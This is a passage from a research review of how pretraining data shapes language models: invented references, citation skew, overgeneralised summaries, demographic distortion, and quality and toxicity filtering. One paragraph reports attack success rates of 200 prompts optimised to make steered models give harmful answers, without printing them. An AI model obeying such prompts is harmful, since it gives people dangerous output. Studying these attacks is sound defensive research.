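| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical articles | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The share of references that could not be matched was higher in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing, which suggests that AI contributed to the rise, though other causes are possible. Most of the growth came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, so removing the worst papers would leave most of the problem. Peer review removed few of the invented references. When they traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

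Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported much lower figures from another audit, published as a letter in The Lancet. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 (about 0.4%) from the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with an invented reference had risen by at least two percentage points in every archive. The two methods differ, since Topaz's team tried to identify individual fabrications. Topaz has called the team's figures "conservative underestimates", according to R&D World. Both audits show the rate rising fast. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers that Topaz's team flagged, and never because of the invented references.

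Repetition makes an invented title easier for a model to learn, but a title that appears only once in a corpus probably has very little effect. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works that Google Scholar already lists because several papers cite them. AI writing also affects more than reference lists. R&D World describes an analysis of over a million papers and preprints in which up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI input, though such signs don't mean that a paper is wrong. A developer could avoid nearly all of this by using only papers from before late 2022, but that would exclude all later research.

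### The advantage of famous papers

Even without fraud or fabrication, the scientific literature is lopsided, because a small number of papers receive a large share of the citations. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model handles this imbalance. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in highly ranked journals, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper had. GPT-4o produced about 274,000 references without a search tool.

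Between 40% and 50% of the references GPT-4o suggested existed. About 90% of these were among the top 10% most cited papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' real reference lists. The gap remained when the researchers compared the existing suggestions with only the most cited entries in each real list. Sociologists call this kind of cumulative advantage the Matthew effect, and GPT-4o strengthened it. But the suggestions fitted the papers' subjects about as well as the real references did, and fewer of them were self-citations.

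GPT-4o, like Galactica, may invent titles more often when the right paper is obscure. Because the comparison excludes invented titles, this may account for part of the skew. Galactica was trained mostly on scientific text, so better sources alone are unlikely to remove the skew.

The skew may already be reaching published work. Zhao and colleagues found that, in papers containing invented references, the real references favoured prominent authors more than the references in comparable papers did. However, many of these papers were written by people with few earlier publications, who may tend to cite well-known work even without AI.

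### Summaries that claim too much

Papers usually limit their conclusions to the people and conditions they studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models keep those limits in their summaries. They had ten models, the newest from early 2025, summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals, and collected 4,900 summaries.

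The researchers looked for three changes that broaden a claim: dropping a quantity or a restriction on who was studied, turning the past tense into the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin. The summary from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

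Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. In summaries written in response to a simple request, the count rose to 89 for LLaMA 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 40 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the full analysis, however, none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

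Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. However, these experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

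Neither this study nor the one by Algaba and colleagues varied the training corpus, so neither shows how training on scientific papers affects a model. The literature could well be one cause of the broad summaries. In the test set, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals contained a broad conclusion, although Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified it. They also suspect that post-training contributes, because human raters may prefer confident and widely applicable answers. The large differences between models make that a serious possibility.

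### Disease and demographic groups

A corpus can misrepresent who gets ill even if every document in it is accurate. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Cross-Care*. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus that includes many biomedical papers. They then gave models template sentences stating that a disease was common in a group, and ranked the groups by the scores the models assigned to the sentences. For 15 of the diseases, they could compare the rankings with official US prevalence rates.

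The comparison used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For models trained only on The Pile, τ between the models' rankings and real prevalence was close to zero at every model size. White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, while Indigenous people often had the highest real rates. For models trained on other corpora, including Llama 3 and Mistral, τ never exceeded 0.35. Continued pretraining on biomedical text changed some rankings but did not bring them closer to real prevalence.

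These results are weaker evidence about the corpus than they appear. Chen and colleagues compared counts of mentions with rates per 10,000 people, and a large group will be mentioned more often even if its members are no more likely to be ill. Their software also counted the "white" in "white blood cells". The models' rankings often disagreed with The Pile's too, so the corpus counts explain only part of what the models did.

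The models in that study are now old, but later work has found similar distortions in model-written text. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* had three Chinese models write clinical cases for medical teaching. In one model's cases of hypertension, 79.2% of the patients were men, compared with 42.4% in national data. The models also overrepresented patients who were Han Chinese, highly educated or well paid.

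### Retrieving papers instead of training on them

A developer can also keep papers outside the model and have software look them up when a user asks a question. OpenScholar, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, works this way. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced the publication of a later version of the paper in *Nature*.

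The system holds 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages. For each question, it retrieves passages from this store and from outside search services, and a second model ranks them by relevance. A language model drafts an answer citing the passages, criticises its draft, searches again if something is missing, and finally checks that the passages support the claims that need a source.

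When Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for recent literature without retrieval, it fabricated citations in 78% to 90% of cases. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the researchers found no fabricated citations in OpenScholar's answers on computer science or biomedicine. Experts preferred answers from OpenScholar's 8-billion-parameter model to those written by other experts 51% of the time.

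Retrieval therefore largely ensures that cited sources exist, at least for people who use such a system, but it doesn't ensure that the sources are right. OpenScholar's final check compares a claim with the retrieved passage, and a fabricated experiment can support a claim as clearly as a real one. The system also can't retrieve unpublished studies. It favours famous papers because one of its searches keeps the ten most cited results for each keyword and its ranking gives extra weight to citation counts. Its developers say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

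Retrieval makes known errors easier to correct. A developer can delete a retracted paper from the retrieval database on the day of the retraction, while a model trained on the paper keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

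## Models trained with and without quality and toxicity filters

Most developers train on filtered text from the open web, so filters affect far more models than the faults of scientific papers do. Longpre and colleagues measured the effects of filtering by training models on filtered and unfiltered versions of The Pile and C4 (a cleaned copy of Common Crawl from 2019).

Their quality filter used a classifier that Google had built for its models GLaM and PaLM. The classifier scores documents from 0 to 1, with lower scores for those more similar to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 and removed every document above the threshold, so a lower threshold means a stricter filter. For toxicity, they used Perspective scores with five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the documents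 rated highest in quality or lowest in toxicity. The inverse toxicity filter removed documents with scores below 0.06.

### Generating and recognising toxic text

The researchers tested each model in three ways. The first test was question answering on subjects from biomedicine to common sense. The second used AUROC to measure how well the model separated toxic posts from harmless ones after further training on labelled examples. The third measured how often the base model produced toxic text. For each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, the researchers sampled 25 continuations and checked whether Perspective gave any of them a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. They also used a set of prompts that name a gender, race or religion.

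This table gives part of the results for C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on the whole corpus:

| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
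| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

Toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognising it. Under the strictest filter, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. On the hardest recognition test, a set of hateful posts designed to fool classifiers, AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.756, probably because a model needs examples of abuse to learn how it differs from ordinary rudeness. Models trained with the inverse filter, which raised the proportion of toxic text, were the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset. A developer building a content moderation tool might therefore want more toxic text in the corpus.

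Toxicity filtering also lowered question-answering scores. Longpre and colleagues note that this could be because the filter left less text for training. However, the strictest quality filter removed even more text and scores still rose slightly, so the loss of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The evidence that quality filtering increases toxic output is weaker than it appears in the table. Much of the increase comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the rate of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to between 3.8% and 4.3%, with margins of error of 0.6 to 0.8 points. In the toxicity experiments, the model trained on unfiltered C4 had a rate of 3.9% on the same prompts, so the baseline varies by about as much as the reported effect. The inverse quality filter also increased toxic output, which is hard to explain if quality is responsible. It is safer to conclude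 that quality filtering did not reduce toxic output. Toxicity filtering had an effect much larger than this noise. On the same prompts, the strictest filter cut the rate from 3.9% to 1.2%.

The circular evaluation that Hartmann and colleagues criticise may still exaggerate that reduction, but it doesn't affect the loss of recognition. Longpre and colleagues also say they ran each experiment only once, because repeating them would have cost too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data across the field as similarly expensive, as well as error-prone and slow to give results.

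### Why a quality filter leaves toxic text in

In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher average quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books are a large part of the reason, because they contain well-edited sentences, which the quality classifier scores highly, along with strong language and sex. Much of the lowest-quality web text is advertising or repetition, which is useless for training but rarely offensive.

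Removing one source at a time from The Pile had similar effects. Leaving out books, which supply about 7% of the text, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition of toxic text by 1.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, which supplies only about 2%, increased toxic output by 4.2%.

A later study of quality classifiers helps to explain what they select. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

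s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref is the document's probability in the preferred reference set and p_web its probability in ordinary web text. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose one type of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, and another makes up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web. The first type scores 0.95 and the second 0.67, although the second is five times as common in the reference set. The classifier favours pages that are unlike the rest of the web.

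Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected in this way. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science quiz. But with most reference sets, filtering beyond a certain strictness made models worse at predicting the reference text itself. The researchers conclude that these filters work mainly by removing noise. By that explanation, a quality filter would be expected to reject well-written abusive pages only if such pages are rarer in the reference set than on the web.

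The quality score also predicted poorly which subjects would benefit from filtering. Longpre and colleagues found that biomedical text ranked low on quality, yet the lightest quality filter raised biomedical question answering by 6.1%. Books ranked high, but every quality filter lowered scores on questions about books.

### Adding toxic text and mitigating it later

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers use pretraining to teach models to recognize toxic text, then reduce toxic output afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger idea that toxic text in the corpus makes later mitigation more effective. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and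 kept the amount of C4 constant, so no model lost clean text. They trained each version twice.

Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, heated argument, then pushing the network away from toxicity also makes it worse at writing about arguments. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

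E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E_i is 0 when a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another.

The researchers first tested the idea on tiny networks that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. With so few dimensions, at least one pair of features must overlap by at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of them reduced their entanglement towards the average of the other features, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on very little toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts.

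For each Olmo model, the researchers fitted a probe (a simple linear classifier) to the internal activity of each of the 384 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. They used 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with high probe accuracy, which matters because the main mitigation method acts only on selected heads.

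These results support only part of the explanation. A more accurate probe shows that toxicity is easier to detect inside the network, but the toxicity direction could still overlap with other directions. The researchers measured entanglement only in the tiny networks. They also used the probes to compare 0% with 25%, although mitigation worked best at about 10%.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing toxic output. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful text, and another was steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the model trained without 4chan text and the second is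 for the model trained with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 with Perspective, and prediction loss indicates how much the method reduced general ability (lower is better).

| Mitigation | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
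| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without mitigation, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but it was less toxic when any of the mitigation methods was used. This benefit was large with DPO and small with supervised fine-tuning.

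The steering results look less one-sided when compared at similar prediction loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model led to almost the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. With these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering is better evidence for the method, because it reduced toxicity on both sets of prompts with almost no loss of general ability.

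Toxicity under steering fell as toxic text increased to around 10% of the corpus, then rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered model trained on clean data. With DPO, the turning point came between 10% and 15%, depending on the prompts. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment, since it may differ for larger models and corpora.

They also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts, which could be due to chance.

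The method is risky for a developer who releases model weights, because anyone can run the more toxic base model without steering. The study also didn't measure stereotypes or political stance. The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, so they could have shifted either in ways that a toxicity score would miss. Nobody will be able to repeat the toxicity measurements exactly once Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but the archive has no scores for newly generated text.

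Two other studies suggest that a developer may not have to choose between deleting toxic text and adding more. One of them, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), describes a system that rewrites the toxic parts of a document and keeps the rest of its meaning. Using text cleaned this way reduced the probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, from 0.42 to 0.18. However, the rewritten text would still contain few examples of abuse, so a model trained only on it might lose some ability to recognise abuse.

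In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining text and found that they could still align the resulting models in the medical domain. Exposure to a kind of text may therefore not be necessary for controlling how a model handles it. But the result may not carry over to toxicity, which is more a manner of writing than a subject.

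### Large models and unfiltered web text

The case for filtering rests mostly on experiments in which compute is scarce. When a developer can afford to train on only part of the web, it makes sense to choose the best part. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the best result that a body of text could give if compute were no constraint:

L*(D) = the lowest loss on separate test text after training on D, over all model sizes M and numbers of training steps N

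Loss here measures how badly a model predicts text. The researchers kept training larger models for longer until the gains levelled off or they ran out of compute.

The five filtered datasets came from a random pool of 670 million tokens, because the whole of Common Crawl was far too big to use. Keeping only English pages left 28.2% of the pool. Removing repetitive pages left 45.3%, and requiring at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", left 50.4%. A fourth filter, modelled on the public dataset RefinedWeb, combined these rules with similar ones and left 13%. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, added deduplication and a quality classifier and left 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. None of the five filters scores text for toxicity.

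The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute it gave the best results at every model size from 330 million parameters upwards. Larger models reached this crossover after less training. The explanation is that early in training, low-quality text takes up steps that could be spent on useful text. But a small filtered dataset soon runs out of new material, and training then repeats the same documents. The unfiltered pool contains all of those documents plus many others, some of which are useful.

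The researchers tested how well the models predicted C4, educational web pages and synthetic textbook-style documents. The better results from training on the unfiltered pool are more surprising because the test text was much cleaner than the pool. Large models still did better on the unfiltered pool when the researchers increased DCLM-Baseline to 100 million tokens from 14 million, which may be too few to train any model properly.

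Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose a linear model must learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, such as predicting good text and predicting junk. The model's rank r limits how many independent patterns it can store. Its lowest possible error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ

where ρ is the number of independent patterns in the data and the σ values measure their strength, from strongest to weakest. If r is at least ρ, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm. If r is smaller, the tasks compete for space. This resembles the account of Li and colleagues, in which concepts interfere with one another because a network has too few dimensions. Real language models are not linear, so the formula illustrates the idea without proving that it applies to them.

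### The extrapolation to 10^30 operations

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion in the Common Crawl collection it came from. To see how the crossover changes with scale, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb with pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text pulled ahead after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, about three passes through a 2-billion-token pool and about ten through the 10-billion-token pool. Reaching the crossover thus took roughly 150 times as much training with a pool 15 times larger. For a model with 80 million parameters, there was no crossover with the largest pool.

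Bigger pools therefore require bigger models as well as longer training. The researchers estimated the compute for each run with a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Mohri and colleagues then fitted two trend lines, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the pool. Both predicted that models trained on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat those trained on RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations. They put the largest recent training runs at around 5 × 10^26 operations, about 1/2,000 of that, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

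The two trend lines give the same total compute but imply very different models. At 10^30 operations, training with 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and some 42 passes through the whole collection, while training with four passes means about 170 trillion parameters. Both predictions also extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. The lines fit the measured points closely, but that is weak evidence that the trend continues so far. The figure mainly suggests that the crossover lies well beyond current training runs.

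### Whether filtering still helps at high compute

Even by Mohri and colleagues' estimate, filtering is still worthwhile for now. *TBDFiltering* (2026) supports this. It trained Google's Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text, chosen either by a filter or at random. The filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common benchmarks. Because both sets were the same size, the gain came from the choice of text. However, the filtered text never ran short, so the experiment did not test the shortage that causes the crossover.

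Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that very strict filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks, and suspected that optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure of quality eventually harms quality itself. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, warn that heavily filtered datasets will become too small as compute budgets grow. A developer with plenty of compute may do best with a looser filter, well before they have enough compute to justify removing it.

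The measured effect of filtering also depends on the metric. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering can improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting text, so a study that measures only prediction loss could miss some of the benefits of filtering. Mohri and colleagues checked three benchmarks and saw roughly the same crossover as before, though the results were much noisier.

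Filters meant to remove a particular ability are a separate case because they are supposed to reduce what a model knows. Rathi and Radford found that such filtering becomes more effective as models grow. For their largest models, removing medical tokens had the same effect on medical ability as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out hazardous biology text left gaps in knowledge that later training did not easily fill. Neither result conflicts with that of Mohri and colleagues, who measured how well a model predicts text in general. A developer with enormous compute could reasonably keep spam in the training data while removing text on a dangerous subject.

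### False text in the unfiltered pool

Mohri and colleagues did not measure bias or calibration. A model that predicts text better may also predict prejudiced text better, and lower loss doesn't guarantee that its confidence matches its accuracy on factual questions. Mohri and colleagues also used no post-training. Their text dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated writing.

They accept that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, and they worked out when a filter would help. In their model, the probability of an answer is the share of similar training documents that give it. Suppose a fraction p of the relevant documents are right, and a filter keeps a fraction t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones. The probability of the right answer after filtering is then

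p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.9, a filter that keeps half of the right documents and a quarter of the wrong ones raises this probability from 0.90 to about 0.95. A filter that keeps 10% of the right documents and 20% of the wrong ones lowers it to 0.82. Filtering helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong documents than of the right ones, and a filter that judges style may not. In this simple model, filtering changes both the model's confidence in a fact and its accuracy, but the researchers did not test this on a trained model.

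Researchers checked how much false text Common Crawl contains. They took questions from four subjects in a standard exam benchmark, searched for documents with matching keywords, and had GPT-5 mini classify whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics the averages were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions they were 5.89 and zero.

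Few people have a reason to spread falsehoods about astronomy exam questions, so this check probably underestimates the problem for disputed subjects. Most of the Dolma documents that took a position on the claim about fluoridated water and cancer supported it, so p is below one half for that claim, and training on more of the same web text would reinforce the error.

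## Whose writing the filters remove

The filters described so far don't use information about who wrote a page, but they can remove one group's writing more often than another's because they act on features that differ between groups. A list of banned words can remove a page about same-sex marriage along with pornography. An English-language filter can reject a shop's page that repeats each paragraph in Chinese. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and books tends to give lower scores to first-person writing.

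Researchers can directly measure whether a filter removes some groups' writing more often than others' by running it on pages whose authors they know something about. Finding out whether the filtering also makes a model serve those groups worse requires training a model on the filtered text. Most of the research covers only removal.

### Ten filters and 10.3 million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) searched Common Crawl for websites with an "about" page, where creators describe themselves. They found 10.3 million, about a quarter of them run by individuals and the rest by organizations. Software identified each site's topic and, where possible, its country and the roles that individuals claimed, such as "teacher" or "illustrator".

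The researchers then took one other page from each site and ran ten filters on it. Four were classifiers trained to recognise text like Wikipedia, books or popular web pages. A fifth scored how closely a page's wording matched Wikipedia's, and a sixth applied the rules DeepMind used for its model Gopher. The other four checked whether a page was in English.

The Gopher rules require at least 50 words, limited repetition and at least two of eight common English words, among other things. They removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The rates varied much more by topic and occupation:

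| Grouping | Least removed | Most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Fashion, 47% |
| Occupation or role | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

For the classifiers, the researchers simulated dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. If scores were unrelated to occupation, the first policy would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages and the second would keep about 10%. With a copy of the GPT-3 classifier, dropping the lowest tenth removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the highest tenth retained 38% of news correspondents' pages.

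The occupations whose pages scored highest depended on the filter's reference text. A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to placed 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth. One trained on Wikipedia alone placed 31% of composers' pages in its top tenth and 19% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy" in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all five model-based quality filters, but the relationship was weak.

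Topic explains much of this pattern. In a regression that also included region, page length and type of author, many topics had a stronger effect on quality scores than the other variables. Ranking pages within each topic, as the Olmo 3 developers did, might therefore narrow the gaps between occupations. But a corpus mix that favours science and software would still favour people who write about them.

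Region mattered more for the English checks. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the affected pages were multilingual, while others were in English but had names of local people, places or products that the software misread as another language. Asia still had the lowest scores on all four checks after the researchers accounted for topic and length. They had already excluded pages that failed a lenient English check, so the full effect may be larger. They found no reliable link between a country's wealth and its scores.

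### School newspapers and a list of banned words

Two earlier studies had found similar patterns. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools, urban counties, or areas with more graduates and more expensive homes.

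Each effect was small on its own. A doubling of home values, for example, went with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. But the effects add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 points between a school with 250 students in a wholly rural county, where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000, and an otherwise identical school with 1,000 students in a wholly urban county, where the figures are 65% and $800,000. However, the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many individual schools would not fit the pattern.

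The articles' content and style may explain this. Among opinion pieces, those about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling an article's length raised it by nine. Nait Saada and colleagues later found a similar length bias in a classifier with a different reference set, and the bias persisted after they removed the long documents from that set.

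In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the blocklist used to filter C4. C4's developers had discarded every page that contained any word on the list, which was originally made for a search engine's autocomplete. Using a program that estimates dialect from wording, Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned other identities.

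### Filters in current use

Developers of newer corpora often filter pages with classifiers that score educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes this process for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used example. The developers had Llama 3 rate sample pages, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that the classifier scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

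These classifiers respond to style as well as content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tested, and between 5% and 7% of the pages moved from a score of 2 or less to above the cutoff. The researchers did not examine who wrote the pages, but scoring encyclopedic prose higher probably disadvantages people who rarely write that way.

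In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence about dialect. Using the same dialect program as Dodge and colleagues, they labelled about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American Language, their term for the dialect. In FineWeb-Edu, the filtered version, the share was 0.0009%, about one-thirtieth as much. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to White mainstream English. The pages in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, so length may explain part of the difference.

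Toxicity filters show large gaps too, but these vary by filter. An earlier study, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that filters for harmful content made vulnerable groups more under-represented in the remaining text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, then compared four filters on sentences from Common Crawl:

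- The blocklist used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 61.4% and 47.3%.
- A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for transgender people, flagging 3.5% of sentences that mentioned them and 5.7% of those that mentioned cisgender people.
- For mentions of Central Americans, the C4 blocklist flagged 99.3%, while the toxicity classifier supplied with the Dolma corpus flagged 8.1%.

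The researchers calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the high values do not mean that the blocklist removes most mentions of these groups from the web. The percentages are better evidence of differences between groups and between filters than of how much text a corpus loses.

### Spam and duplicates

Defenders of filtering could reply that many of the removed pages are spam or duplicates. If one group's websites contain more of these, a filter that works well will remove more of that group's pages.

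This explains some of the results in *AboutMe*. Pages most often failed the Gopher rules because of their length (20% of all pages), followed by repetition (13%). On fashion sites, the figures were 33% and 25%. When Lucy and colleagues read low-scoring pages on fashion and online shopping, they found lists of product names and specifications, from which a language model learns little. But the rules also removed 35% of pages from photography sites, mostly because they were too short, even though a photographer's portfolio may contain few words without being spam.

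Duplicates are a weaker explanation because the researchers sampled only one page per site besides the "about" page. A site with hundreds of near-identical pages therefore counted once, though copies on different sites could still have affected the results.

The reply is strongest against the findings on African American English. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 pages that the dialect program had labelled as African American Language. The judges found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate reported by Dodge and colleagues therefore probably includes a lot of keyword spam, and the drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may too.

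The C4 blocklist removed many pages of the kind it was meant to remove, but also many others. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into clusters by subject, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. But when the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged only 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

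Students write the articles in school newspapers, so spam does not explain the results for them. Higher scores among these newspapers did not reflect greater reliability either. When Gururangan and colleagues ran the same filter on about 17,600 professional news articles, they found no significant difference in scores between outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable.

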